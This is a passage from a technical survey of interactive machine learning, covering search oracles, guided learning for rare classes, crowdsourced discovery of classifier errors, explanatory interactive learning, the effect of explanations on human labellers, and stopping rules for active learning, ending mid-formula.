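### A counterexample to every remaining rule

Angluin's methods have to work whichever counterexample the teacher returns, and some counterexamples are nearly useless. Suppose the positives lie between 0.30 and 0.41 and between 0.80 and 0.85, but the learner considers only rules with a single interval. It knows that 0.35 is positive and 0.60 is negative, and its current guess is 0.30 to 0.40. The teacher could correctly return 0.4001 as a positive the guess misses. This moves one end of the guess only slightly and reveals nothing about the second interval. In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016), Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues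 therefore changed what the teacher has to find.

In their model, the learner has two sources of help, or oracles. LABEL gives the label of a case that the learner picks. SEARCH takes a version space V and returns a case that every rule in V gets wrong, with its correct label:

SEARCH(V) = (x, h\*(x)) such that h(x) ≠ h\*(x) for every h in V, or "none" if there is no such x

Here h\* is the best rule available. The objection at 0.4001 no longer qualifies, because some of the remaining intervals include that point, so the learner is in doubt about it and can resolve the doubt by asking for an ordinary label. But 0.82 does qualify. No interval can contain 0.35 and 0.82 while leaving out 0.60, so every remaining rule wrongly marks 0.82 as negative. SEARCH sends the teacher to the part of the input space where the learner has no doubts and will never ask for a label. Beygelzimer and colleagues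 describe this as a way to formalise a counterexample away from the decision boundary.

A counterexample of this kind also proves that the hypothesis space is too small. Beygelzimer and colleagues prepare for this with a nested series of spaces, H₀ ⊂ H₁ ⊂ H₂ and so on, each richer than the last. For intervals, H₀ contains only the rule "everything is negative", and Hₖ contains every rule with up to k intervals. Their algorithm, LARCH, repeats these steps:

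1. It calls SEARCH on the current version space.
2. If a counterexample comes back, it moves to the smallest space with a rule that fits every label so far.
3. If none comes back, it tightens its tolerance for error, or stops if the tolerance is already at the target.
4. It uses LABEL to resolve the remaining disagreements to within the tolerance.

People often give a learner a few positive examples to start with. The opening call to SEARCH covers this practice, because any positive example contradicts the hypothesis that everything is negative.

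The potential gain depends on how much is in dispute among rules that are almost equally good. It is large for intervals, where the blind search for a first positive can take on the order of 1/ε label queries. Once the learner has a positive example from each of k intervals and a negative between each pair, only the ends are in dispute. For k intervals, LARCH makes at most k + log₂(1/ε) calls to SEARCH, and its label queries grow roughly as

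k³ log(1/ε) + k² log³(1/ε)

Tightening the error from 0.001 to 0.000001 multiplies 1/ε by 1,000 but this expression by at most 8. There is no such exponential gain for a cut-off, where label queries already take only about log₂(1/ε) steps. In general, Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that a suitable call to SEARCH can replace any correctly answered label query and narrow the disagreement at least as much. They still use LABEL wherever it makes progress because they expect SEARCH to take more effort from the teacher.

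LARCH's guarantee depends on the theory's assumption that the answer "none" means no counterexample exists. This is the weak point, because a moderator who gives up after ten minutes may have missed one. The assumption that a counterexample carries the right label is easier to accept, because people who choose what to report will usually report a clear case, whereas a label query can force them to decide on a borderline one.

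### Searching instead of labelling

Attenberg and Provost had already tried searching in practice, without such guarantees. They worked on software that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages, where as few as one page in ten million may belong to the class of interest. Even at one in a thousand, someone would have to label 30,000 random pages to collect 30 positives. They proposed guided learning, in which people look for examples of each class instead of labelling what the learner picks.

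Guided learning improved the models much faster than active learning on all six text collections tested, where positives ranged from one document in 20 to one in 200. One collection was also tested with the positive class at different levels of rarity. With one positive in 10,000 documents, neither random sampling nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find any positives in 10,000 labels.

These experiments simulated the search by drawing half of each batch at random from the known positives and half from the negatives, so a rare kind of positive turned up in proportion to its share of the positives. A real searcher would probably find the obvious kinds and miss the rest. On the other hand, guided learning sometimes ran out of positives because the collections held few, which would be less of a problem on the web.

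The comparison also depends on how much of the budget a search uses. For the newsgroup posts, the two methods were about equal when finding one example used as much of the budget as eight labels. Attenberg and Provost report that crowd workers could find several hundred rare pages at about twice the price of labelling them. In the car-price experiment by Suh and colleagues, finding an example took about six times as long as labelling one. Both ratios are below eight, but that break-even point is for one data set and would fall if positives were more common.

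At the break-even price, combining guided learning with uncertainty sampling beat using either alone. The system began with guided learning and switched to uncertainty sampling when further searching was no longer worthwhile. It did not switch back, and the timing of the switch depended on a threshold that someone had to set beforehand.

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2018), in *Active Learning with Unbalanced Classes & Example-Generation Queries*, let the system switch back and forth between asking for labels and asking for a search for positive examples. They priced a label at 3 cents and a search for a positive at 15 cents. At those prices, labelling random examples finds positives more cheaply if they make up more than a fifth of the data. If they make up 2 percent, searching finds ten times as many per dollar. Since the system doesn't know the proportion, it keeps an estimate of what each method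 costs per positive. It uses the method that looks cheaper but occasionally tries the other.

Lin and colleagues tested their system on news headlines, using real examples that crowd workers had found on the web. Averaged over topics and degrees of rarity, it scored 14.3 points higher than Attenberg and Provost's combination on a measure that tracks the classifier's quality as the budget is spent. In a simulated run with one positive per 999 negatives, the system started with labels, switched to searches, then returned to labels once the classifier had improved. They also tested near misses, made by editing a positive example until it became negative. Priced at 10 cents, this task was never the best option at any degree of rarity.

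A more recent comparison suggests that the benefit is limited to rare classes. In *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022) simulated a user who labels 200 Amazon reviews. The classifier used text features from RoBERTa, a larger relative of the model in Silcock and Löwe's experiment. The simulated user searched with queries collected from five data scientists, such as "Oscar" and "IMDB" for film and television reviews. Searching until the user found two reviews in the target class helped substantially when that class made up 6 percent of the reviews, but made little difference at 25, 62 or 78 percent.

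The real queries worked about as well as an idealised search that returned randomly chosen positives and negatives in equal numbers. This result removes some of the doubt about Attenberg and Provost's simulation, though film reviews are easier to search for than veiled threats.

### Paying people to fool a classifier

These experiments measured how searching improves a classifier overall. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) looked directly for confident errors. They paid crowd workers to submit web pages that a classifier for hate speech or one for adult content would misclassify. Hate speech made up less than 0.1 percent of pages. If a classifier is wrong about 5 percent of each class, someone checking its output at random has to read about 20,000 pages to find one piece of hate speech it missed.

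It took several attempts to get the incentives right. In the first version, workers waited up to several hours for human judges to tell them whether they had succeeded. When the system began showing the classifier's output immediately, workers discovered that harmless pages wrongly flagged as hate speech were much easier to find, and submitted those. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version had separate tasks for the two kinds of error and paid up to 50 cents per error, in proportion to the classifier's confidence.

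The researchers compared the submissions with a standard check in which students inspected pages drawn evenly from each level of confidence:

| Classifier | Errors among pages in the standard check | Errors among pages workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

The standard check could have raised its yield by inspecting more pages near the boundary, but it would have found fewer confident errors. A quarter of the errors that workers found were pages that the classifier had passed as harmless with 100 percent confidence, whereas most of the errors that the standard check found were close to the boundary.

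The errors the workers found had something in common, because a new model trained on some of them could classify the rest fairly well. That model did badly on the errors from the standard check, and a model trained on those did badly on the workers' finds. Searching and checking therefore uncovered different faults.

Attenberg and colleagues didn't show that adding the pages to the training data improves the classifier, and they warn that giving too much weight to extreme mistakes can damage a model. They also didn't compare the two methods at equal cost, so it's unclear whether paying up to 50 cents per error is good value.

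### Where searchers don't look

A search can introduce the same kind of gap that it is meant to close. Silcock and Löwe give the example of collecting news coverage of contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to be a useful search term. "Birth control" seems precise, but articles that use that term lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives. The person searching can't correct for this because they don't know which part of the class is missing. If they did, they could search for it. In Silcock and Löwe's table, asking about doubtful cases after a skewed search tends to preserve the skew, while asking about unfamiliar ones can reduce it.

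Skewed examples also distort the estimate of how good the classifier is, a problem Attenberg and Provost call "particularly insidious". If the test examples come from the same search or keyword filter as the training examples, they lack the same groups, so the estimate leaves out the classifier's errors on those groups.

Label queries also distort the learner's estimate of its own performance. In Levonian and colleagues' simulations, the system based this estimate on the labels it had collected. After 200 labels, uncertainty sampling made the estimate more than 0.1 too low, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three of the four tasks, and too high for the rarest class. Choosing two of every ten reviews at random and scoring the classifier only on those reduced the bias but made the estimate noisier because it used fewer reviews.

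Beat the Machine avoids part of the problem by recruiting many people with different ideas of what to try and immediately showing each person whether an idea worked. Attenberg and colleagues mention hate speech aimed at dwarves and at data miners, both real cases that few moderators would think to search for. But workers saw only the result for each page they tried, so they had to find the classifier's blind spots by trial and error.

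Attenberg and Provost wanted tools that would steer searchers away from cases the model already recognises. In theory, SEARCH does this by ruling out any case on which the remaining rules disagree. A moderator can't inspect a version space, though, and needs a readable account of what the filter has learned. The global explanations in explanatory guided learning are meant to provide one, but a misleading explanation would send the moderator to search in the wrong place.

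## What should the machine show its teacher, and does showing it help?

A moderator who can see the reasons for a filter's answers can correct the reasons as well as the answers. In simulations, such corrections fix faults that labels alone leave in place. But if the filter explains only its own queries, the explanations don't cover the messages it never asks about. A summary of the whole model covers those too, though the evidence that it helps comes from simulated teachers. In the main experiment with people, explanations helped teachers judge how far a model had progressed. They did not make the model more accurate, and teachers who knew little about the task accepted more of its mistakes.

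### Correcting the reason as well as the answer

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed explanatory interactive learning, in which the learner explains its queries and the teacher can correct the explanations. Their program, CAIPI, adds this to active learning. One round with the forum filter might go like this:

1. The filter picks a message it is unsure about, "enjoy the derby, you clown".
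2. It predicts that the message is abusive.
3. It highlights the words that counted most, "clown" and "derby". It has learned to associate "derby" with abuse because many of its abusive examples date from the week of a local derby.
4. The moderator confirms the label but marks "derby" as irrelevant.
5. CAIPI copies the message a few times with other words in place of "derby", such as "enjoy the weekend, you clown", and labels every copy abusive.
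6. The filter retrains on the original message and the copies.

For the third step, CAIPI uses a method called LIME. LIME makes many altered versions of the message, for example by leaving words out, and runs the filter on each. It then looks for a simple weighted sum of words, g, that reproduces the filter's output, f, as closely as possible around the original message x. To do this, it minimises

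Σ s(x, x′) · (f(x′) − g(x′))²

over the altered versions x′, where s gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. Only a few words may have a weight other than zero, and those words are the explanation. Because the altered versions are random, two runs can highlight different words, so Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times and kept the words that came up most often.

If the prediction is wrong, CAIPI asks only for the right label. The correction in step 4 is for predictions that are "right for the wrong reasons", which ordinary active learning can't detect because the teacher's label confirms the prediction.

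Sometimes a learner cannot work out which rule its teacher means from labels alone, however many it gets. Teso and Kersting used small coloured images with two possible rules, one about the four corners and one about three pixels in the top row. Every image satisfied both rules or neither, so the labels fitted both rules equally well. When a simulated teacher marked the irrelevant pixels, a classifier designed for rules with few features moved towards the intended rule. A standard classifier hardly changed, although it could represent either rule, because it could also satisfy the corrections with a mixture of the two.

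In a larger test, they added a small patch to a corner of each of 70,000 fashion product images. The shade of the patch revealed the correct label in the training images but was random in the test images. A neural network trained without corrections relied on the patch and got 48 percent of the test images right. With one counterexample per training image, it got 82 percent right. With more counterexamples, it passed the 85 percent achieved by another method, which penalises the network directly for using the marked pixels. Teso and colleagues report that later systems adopted such a penalty, partly because it avoids storing the counterexamples. Every training image came with a perfect correction, so the test can't show how many corrections a person would have to make.

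Teso and Kersting also asked 17 undergraduates to judge a fictional system that was learning to recognise images with two white corners at the top. The students watched three sessions of five rounds each. The images, predictions and labels were identical in all three, with mistakes in the first three rounds and correct answers in the last two. Only the explanations differed:

| Students who answered "yes" | No explanations | Explanations that became correct | Explanations that stayed wrong |
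|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn to classify images correctly? | 65% | 77% | 29% |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to test it on 10 random images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

Wrong explanations lowered the students' confidence in the system's answers much more than correct ones raised it. That is a reasonable response to a system with the wrong rule, but the sample is tiny, and each student accounts for about six percentage points. Every student also saw all three sessions, which makes the contrast between sessions easy to notice, and none of the students did any teaching.

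### When the queries oversell the model

A model can have good reasons for its answer to every query and still be badly wrong elsewhere. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* describes how this could mislead a teacher. The learner's predictions and explanations become good around the cases it asks about, and the teacher, who sees nothing else, concludes that the model works well everywhere. Narrative bias is the gap between how good the model looks on the examples it shows and how good it is overall. Popordanoska and colleagues define it as

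NB = (1/T) Σ Lₜ(xₜ) − R_T

Here xₜ is the query in round t, and Lₜ(xₜ) is the model's loss (the penalty for any error) on that query in that round. R_T is the model's expected loss over all inputs after T rounds. If the queries make the model look better than it is, their average loss is lower than R_T and NB is negative.

The filter from the previous section missed 100 abusive messages in an archive of 50,000. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 2 harmless messages among its 40 queries, for an average loss of 0.05 on those queries. If one missed abusive message is as bad as 100 false alarms, the loss over the archive is 100 × 100 / 50,000 = 0.20. NB is then 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, and the queries make the filter look better than it is. If every error counts equally, the loss over the archive is only 0.002 and NB is about +0.05. The queries then make the filter look worse than it is, because they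 were the hardest messages.

In their experiments, Popordanoska and colleagues measured the bias with F1 scores instead of losses. An F1 score combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged the score across classes and defined the bias as the average on the queries minus the average on the test data. Because a high F1 score is good and a high loss is bad, the sign is reversed, and a positive value here means that the queries make the model look better than it is.

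Uncertainty sampling overstated the model's performance by 0.34 on artificial data designed to produce confident mistakes, but understated it on 12 of 15 ordinary data sets. Showing people the queries therefore risks overstating performance when the learner makes serious confident errors, but does not generally do so. The experiments measured only the evidence a teacher would see, not what human teachers concluded from it.

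### Showing the whole model in a few rules

Explanatory guided learning gives the teacher an overview and leaves the choice of examples to them. Each round has five steps:

1. Fit the model to the labelled examples.
2. Distil it into a simple summary, usually of 5 to 30 rules.
3. Show the teacher each rule with the cases it covers.
4. Receive one or more counterexamples, which are cases that the rules get wrong.
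5. Add them to the training data with their correct labels, then refit the model.

In the second step, the program looks for the rule set that disagrees least with the model, with a penalty for complexity. A heavier penalty makes the summary easier to read but less faithful to the model. In their experiments, Popordanoska and colleagues took the rules from a decision tree trained to imitate the model. The tree usually scored above 0.8 on F1 when measured against the model's answers.

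The teacher can scan the cases under each rule for errors, or spot a bad rule and think of a counterexample. A summary of the forum filter might include the rule "no insult, so acceptable". A moderator could immediately offer the counterexample "I know which bus you take home", a message the filter would never have asked about. An accuracy score from a random sample of messages would measure how often the filter fails, but wouldn't show the moderator where to look.

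Popordanoska and colleagues prove that an ideal teacher could train a model well by seeing only such summaries. They adapt an algorithm that Dasgupta and colleagues published in 2019, in which the teacher compares the current summary, g, with a summary of the correct rule, g\*, on every possible input. With probability at least 1 − δ, teaching ends within

TD(g\*) · log₂(2|X|) rounds

where TD(g\*) is the teaching dimension of the correct summary and |X| is the number of possible inputs. The expected number of examples is at most

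(1 + TD(g\*) · log₂(2|X|)) · (ln |G| + ln(1/δ))

where |G| is the number of possible summaries. Suppose the correct summary has a teaching dimension of 10, there are a million possible summaries and 50,000 messages, and δ is 0.05. The limits are then about 166 rounds and 2,800 examples. This is far above the minimum of 10, so the formula is more useful as evidence that the method can work than as an estimate of the work involved.

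The teacher also pays a price for seeing a summary instead of the model. Let h be the trained model, h\* the correct rule, and ρ the largest possible loss between any model and its summary. By the triangle inequality,

L(h, h\*) ≤ L(h, g) + L(g, g\*) + L(g\*, h\*) ≤ L(g, g\*) + 2ρ

When the two summaries match, L(g, g\*) is zero, but an error of up to 2ρ can remain. If a summary can disagree with its model on 5 percent of messages, the filter could still be wrong on 10 percent. The threats and other abuse that the filter missed made up only 0.2 percent of the archive, so the filter could meet this guarantee without ever learning to catch them. A more detailed summary would reduce ρ but give the moderator more to read.

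### Tests with simulated teachers

Popordanoska and colleagues compared their method with several rivals, all starting from five labelled examples and adding 100 more, one at a time. The artificial data had 100 red points in 25 small clusters, scattered among 941 blue ones. The table gives F1 scores for this task and a selection of the others, averaged over the whole run:

| Data set | Uncertainty sampling | Uncertain but typical cases | Guided learning | Explanatory guided learning |
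|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| "wine" | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| "german" | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| "phoneme" | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| "banknote" with planted mistakes | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

On the clustered data, the active learners kept asking for labels in the few red clusters they had already found. In guided learning, the simulated teacher can't see the model, and it often supplied more points from those same clusters. When the simulated teacher was shown the rules, it found most of the missing clusters.

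The results for the other data sets are mixed. Explanatory guided learning had the best or joint-best average score on 8 of the 15 ordinary data sets. The researchers then planted confident mistakes in each one by flipping the labels of ten random clusters of examples and giving those examples 25 times the normal weight. This should have favored the method, but it was best or joint best on only 7 of the 15. Most differences were small in either direction, so the case for better accuracy depends heavily on the artificial task.

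The method also had the lowest narrative bias on every data set, but this follows largely from the protocol. The teacher supplies only cases that the model gets wrong, so the F1 score on those cases is zero and the bias is minus the F1 score on the test data. On the "australian" data, the F1 score was 0.83 and the bias was −0.83. The bias figures for the data sets with planted mistakes are unusable, because some of the values for competing methods are above 10 and a difference between two F1 scores can't be more than 1.

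The simulated teacher knew every correct label and picked the worst rule about 90 percent of the time. Popordanoska and colleagues also tried less attentive teachers, and performance on the tasks they examined hardly fell. On "german" it improved, which fits with random examples beating the method there. But even the least attentive simulated teacher returned a real mistake whenever the chosen rule contained one. A person might misread the rule or overlook the mistake. A person would also take time to read up to 30 rules after every update, but the comparison counts each round as equal to one answered query.

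Evidence on how people handle such rules is limited. Teso and colleagues describe a study of a tic-tac-toe program in which people were more satisfied when they could create, edit or remove its rules, but this doesn't show that accuracy improved.

### What explanations did for human teachers

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, tested local explanations on people teaching a model as it learned. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed results from 36 of them. The model predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants first practised on 20 records with the answers revealed, and could consult income statistics throughout.

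Each participant then answered 20 queries from an early model and 20 from a late one, in random order. The early model started with two labelled examples and was 50 to 55 percent accurate. The late model had received 200 correct answers from a simulation. Twelve people only supplied labels, 12 also saw the model's prediction, and 12 saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that influenced it most.

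| | Label only | Prediction shown | Prediction and explanation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in early model's accuracy (points) | 13.7 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Gain in late model's accuracy (points) | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Correct human labels, early | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Correct human labels, late | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Labels that matched the early model's prediction | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
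| Labels that matched the late model's prediction | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |

The explanations had no detectable effect on how much the models improved. The late-stage model had almost no room to improve, so only the early stage could have shown a benefit.

The bottom two rows suggest anchoring, a tendency to shift one's judgement towards an answer already seen. Anchoring is a particular problem in active learning because the learner requests labels for the cases where its own predictions are least reliable. The early model here was also barely better than a coin toss.

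The effect of the explanation depended on how well people knew the task, as measured by their practice scores. Seeing the explanation, rather than the prediction alone, helped more knowledgeable participants label correctly but made less knowledgeable ones label worse and agree more often with wrong predictions. Ghai and colleagues had expected the less knowledgeable participants to benefit most. The size of this effect is very uncertain because each group had only 12 people and there were many possible interactions to test. The extra errors did no measurable harm to the models.

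The clearest benefit of explanations was that people's trust better matched the model's accuracy. On a five-point scale, people who saw explanations rated their trust in deploying the early model at 2.42 and the late model at 2.99. People who only supplied labels rated the early model, which was 67 percent accurate, at 3.14 and the late model, which was 80 percent accurate, at 3.00. Explanations lowered trust in the weaker model and barely changed trust in the better one.

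Participants in the explanation group could also comment on the model's reasons, and 142 of their comments contained usable feedback. In 81 of these, they wanted a feature to count for more or less, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". In another 28, they wanted to remove a feature, add one or reverse a feature's effect. CAIPI's corrections can only mark a feature as irrelevant, so they would not capture most of this feedback. Some participants misunderstood the chart. One who objected that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000" had overlooked the bar for the low base rate, which outweighed the others.

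The models in this experiment learned only from the labels, not from the comments. So the study tests whether seeing explanations improves people's labels, but not Teso and Kersting's main proposal, that correcting the explanations produces a better model.

### Explanations from language models

He, Naphade and Huang (2025), in *Prompting in the Dark*, studied people who teach by rewriting instructions. Twenty participants wrote a prompt telling a language model how to rate the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. They then inspected its labels, with or without its explanations, and revised the prompt. After at least four rounds, only 9 of the 20 had improved the model's accuracy, measured against labels the participants assigned by hand at the end of the session.

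He and colleagues warn that tools should guard against people relying too heavily on the model's labels. Such reliance would also inflate this measure of accuracy, because participants assigned their own labels after several rounds of reading the model's answers. If their labels had shifted towards those answers, the true rate of improvement could be even lower. He and colleagues recommend labelling at least a small set by hand before starting. They also doubt that explanations would save effort on short texts, since after reading a tweet, choosing a label usually takes less work than checking an explanation.

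Most labelling tools don't influence people in this way. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026) covers 36 works on label annotation and reports that annotators in these systems can't see the model's predictions. The review recommends showing the prediction and its confidence beside each item so that people can concentrate on disagreements, but it lists as an open question how to balance this against the risk of biasing them. Ghai and colleagues suggest two compromises, which they did not test. People could give their own answer before seeing the explanation, or the machine could show part of its reasoning without revealing the prediction.

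### Questions that reveal what the learner knows

A teacher can learn something about the learner from its questions. In *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021), a robot learns how to put away dishes by showing a person two movements and asking which is better. Suppose it has already learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a low movement that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't. The answer would settle the height, but the person would naturally think the robot was still unsure about the stacking.

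A more revealing question would show two movements that both stack the dishes but vary in height along the way. If the average height is the same in both, however, the robot learns nothing from the answer. Habibian and colleagues therefore choose the question Q that maximises

I(θ\*; q | Q) + λ · b(z\*)

The first term is the information the answer q is expected to give about the person's preferences θ\*. In the second, z\* describes what the robot would currently do and which parts of that behaviour it is unsure about. The function b estimates how strongly a person who has seen the last few questions would believe that description. It assumes people regard whatever is the same in both options as settled and whatever varies as uncertain. The designer sets λ to control how much revealing matters. As the robot learns, the first term shrinks towards zero, so its questions become more revealing.

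In an online study, 50 people watched the robot ask revealing questions and correctly judged which preferences it was sure of. In simulations, purely informative questions showed the person no more about the robot's learning than random questions did, and the robot learned no more from purely revealing questions than from random ones. The combined method taught the robot about as quickly as the informative questions did, while also keeping the person up to date.

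Two studies with a real robot arm, each with 10 people, had similar results. In the first, participants found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing, but saw no significant difference in what the robot had learned. In the second, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 combined questions, participants could tell that the robot had learned where to put the cup but not which one to pick up. After 12 informative questions, they were unsure about everything, including what the robot had learned correctly.

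Participants in the second study could also stop teaching once they thought the robot was ready to put away the dishes. It was typically ready after two to four questions. People stopped after about six of the combined questions, but they answered all 12 of the informative ones without ever judging the robot ready. For these teachers, showing what the robot knew cut the number of answers they gave by about half, even though the robot learned no faster.

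This was a simple test, with ten people and two or three preferences, and some participants were confused when one movement had the right height and the other the right stacking. The method also gives people little chance to act on what they see. If the robot were certain of the wrong place for the dishes, both movements would stack them there and the person could notice the mistake. But they could only answer with the first movement, the second, or "I don't know", so they couldn't tell the robot that both were wrong.

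## How can the machine tell that new labels have stopped changing it?

The machine can compare successive versions of its model on the same unlabelled examples. If new labels hardly change the answers, the model has reached a plateau. In simulations, stopping at that point saved most of the labels and on average lost no accuracy. But a model can also stop changing because its queries miss a group of cases, because it can't represent what the teacher means, or because the labels contradict each other. A plateau alone therefore doesn't justify stopping training, but it is a good reason to ask the teacher to look.

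### When to hand over

Popordanoska and colleagues proposed three triggers for switching from label queries to a global explanation: a fixed interval, a request from the teacher, and a sign that the labels the machine requests have little effect.

A fixed interval needs no measurement, but someone has to guess in advance how quickly the model will learn. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) raises the same objection to a method that changes how it chooses queries after a set number of rounds, because nobody can tune that number beforehand. A request from the teacher works if the teacher already suspects a problem, but the teacher has little reason to ask when the queries make the model look better than it is.

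The remaining trigger depends on the model's actual progress. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* suggests that the machine warn the teacher whenever feedback has little impact. This could happen because the query selection is "stuck" or because the teacher misunderstands the machine. The paper doesn't specify how to measure the impact or how small it must be to prompt a warning.

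Popordanoska and colleagues did not test the mixture, and nobody appears to have published a test since. The closest experiment is the one in which Lin and colleagues alternated label queries with searches, without explanations. Their system didn't wait for a plateau. Before each batch of 50 examples, it chose the method v with the lowest value of

estimated cost per positive − √(c · log N / nᵥ)

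where nᵥ is how often it has used that method, N is the total for all methods, and c controls how readily it experiments. The subtracted term is large for a neglected method, so each one gets another try eventually.

The older system they compared it with, by Attenberg and Provost, did look for a plateau. It estimated the slope of its learning curve from the labels collected so far, and switched from searches to label queries once the slope fell below 0.00005. Lin and colleagues found that these estimates could be "wildly wrong", which made the system switch far too early or far too late. For example, if positives were common and the classifier kept improving, it could keep paying for expensive searches for a very long time. This is discouraging for the low-impact trigger, but the slope measure had to estimate accuracy from a few labels, while comparing two models' answers requires none.

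### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is the flip rate. The machine sets aside a fixed reference set R of unlabelled messages and, after each batch of labels, calculates the share that the new model answers differently from the old one:

flip rate = (number of x in R with h_new(x) ≠ h_old(x)) / |R|

This can be misleading when one class is rare. Suppose two successive filters each mark 10 of 1,000 messages as abusive, but only 7 of these are the same. The flip rate is just 0.6 percent, even though 3 of every 10 messages that one filter flags are acceptable to the other. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that researchers often use to compare human annotators, corrects for agreement by chance:

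κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

A_o is the share of items on which the models agree. A_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at its usual rates. Here A_o is 0.994 and A_e is 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802, so κ is about 0.70, which is far from stable.

Both measures compare answers. For a learner with a countable version space, it is also possible to measure how much a label narrows down the rules:

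realised information gain = log₂(rules before / rules after)

In the toy filter, the label for "SHUT UP YOU IDIOT" provided no information, and the other three labels provided one bit each. The realised gain can differ a lot from the expected gain, which the learner calculates before requesting a label. Suppose the filter still has all eight checklists and requests a label for "good match tonight", which has none of the three features. Only the empty checklist marks it as abusive, so the expected gain is 0.54 bits. The label "acceptable" eliminates one checklist and provides 0.19 bits, while "abusive" would eliminate seven and provide 3 bits. A single low gain may therefore just mean that the answer was unsurprising. If the gains stay well below expectation over many queries, the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty is probably wrong.

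Most models have too many possible settings to count. Ishibashi and Hino (2021), in *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability*, instead use a probability distribution over the settings and measure how far each label shifts it. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when the distribution stays the same. They prove that the expected error can't rise or fall by more than r times the range of possible losses, where r solves

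(1 + r) · ln(1 + r) − r = D

with D taken in the matching direction, since the divergence from old to new can differ from that from new to old. For small shifts, r is roughly √(2D), so even a divergence of 0.01 allows the error to change by 14 percent of the range. Ishibashi and Hino add up r for both directions and stop when the sum falls to a chosen fraction of its value after the first query. They report that the same fraction suits different data sets as long as the type of model stays the same. The proof doesn't assume independent examples, which matters because an active learner picks each example in light of earlier ones.

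### Stopping when the predictions are stable

Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker (2009) proposed the best-known rule of this type in *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions*. They apply each new model to the same 2,000 randomly chosen unlabelled examples, called the stop set, and use kappa to measure its agreement with the previous model. Training ends when the average of the last three kappa values reaches 0.99. Using three values guards against stopping because two models happened to agree just before a larger change.

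They chose these settings on separate data and then used them unchanged on 11 text data sets. The learners were support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with a boundary. The table shows three of the data sets and the overall average, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Data set | Labels when the rule stopped | F1 | Labels in the full set | F1 with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
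| Spam email (TREC) | 2,100 | 98.3 | 56,000 | 98.5 |
| Newsgroup posts | 678 | 60.9 | 11,280 | 54.8 |
| DNA names in biology texts | 4,020 | 82.4 | 67,220 | 84.3 |
| Average of all 11 | 2,152 | 81.7 | 28,509 | 81.3 |

The rule used less than a tenth of the labels on average. F1 scores were equal overall, but stopping early scored lower than using every label on 7 of the 11 data sets. Gains on the other four offset those losses, mainly on the newsgroup posts, where the additional labels made the classifier worse. Users who want to give up less accuracy can raise the threshold. On a smaller spam collection, raising it from 0.97 to 0.995 increased the number of labels from 224 to 364 and F1 from 90.9 to 96.0.

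Bloodgood and Grothendieck (2015), in *Analysis of Stopping Active Learning based on Stabilizing Predictions*, later proved why high agreement goes with stable performance. If kappa between two models exceeds T, their F1 scores on the stop set, now on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by at most

4(1 − T) / T

At the usual threshold of 0.99, the limit is 0.04. It falls to 0.02 if every example that both models mark as positive really is positive. But the theorem limits only the change from one model to the next. Both models can still be badly wrong, and small changes can add up to a large one.

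Bloodgood and Grothendieck also warn that estimates of kappa become noisy when chance agreement is close to 1, as it is for rare classes. If the filter flags only 20 messages in a stop set of 2,000, one additional flag lowers kappa from 1 to about 0.975. The remedy is a larger stop set, which takes more computation but no more labelling.

The stop set also has to be random. *Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (2022) points out that models may agree on a biased set without agreeing on the data they will see in use. The messages left in the pool become biased over time because the learner keeps removing the ones it is unsure about.

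### How the stopping rules compare

Ishibashi and Hino divide stopping rules into those based on estimated accuracy, on confidence and on stability. Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Hitting the Target*, compared 13 rules on nine data sets, repeating each run 30 times. These are five of their results for SVMs. The last column shows how closely the quantity that each rule monitors followed the classifier's accuracy:

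| Rule | Training stops when | Runs in which it stopped | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilizing predictions | average kappa reaches 0.99 | 100% | 0.85 |
| Classification change | no prediction on the unlabelled examples changes | 100% | 0.73 |
| Overall uncertainty | uncertainty over the unlabelled examples falls to 0.01 | 83% | 0.69 |
| Entropy-MCS | the most uncertain example falls to 0.01 | 11% | 0.47 |
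| Contradictory information | confidence in mistaken predictions on the queries falls three times running | 100% | 0.08 |

Both stability rules stopped labelling close to the point where accuracy levelled off. The confidence rules often didn't stop it at all, since a few examples can stay uncertain indefinitely. With small neural networks, however, the stabilizing predictions rule never stopped labelling on one data set, so a machine that relies on this rule also needs a limit on the number of labels.

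The best time to stop depends on the use. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues calculate the total cost as

C = (1 − a) · m · n + j · l

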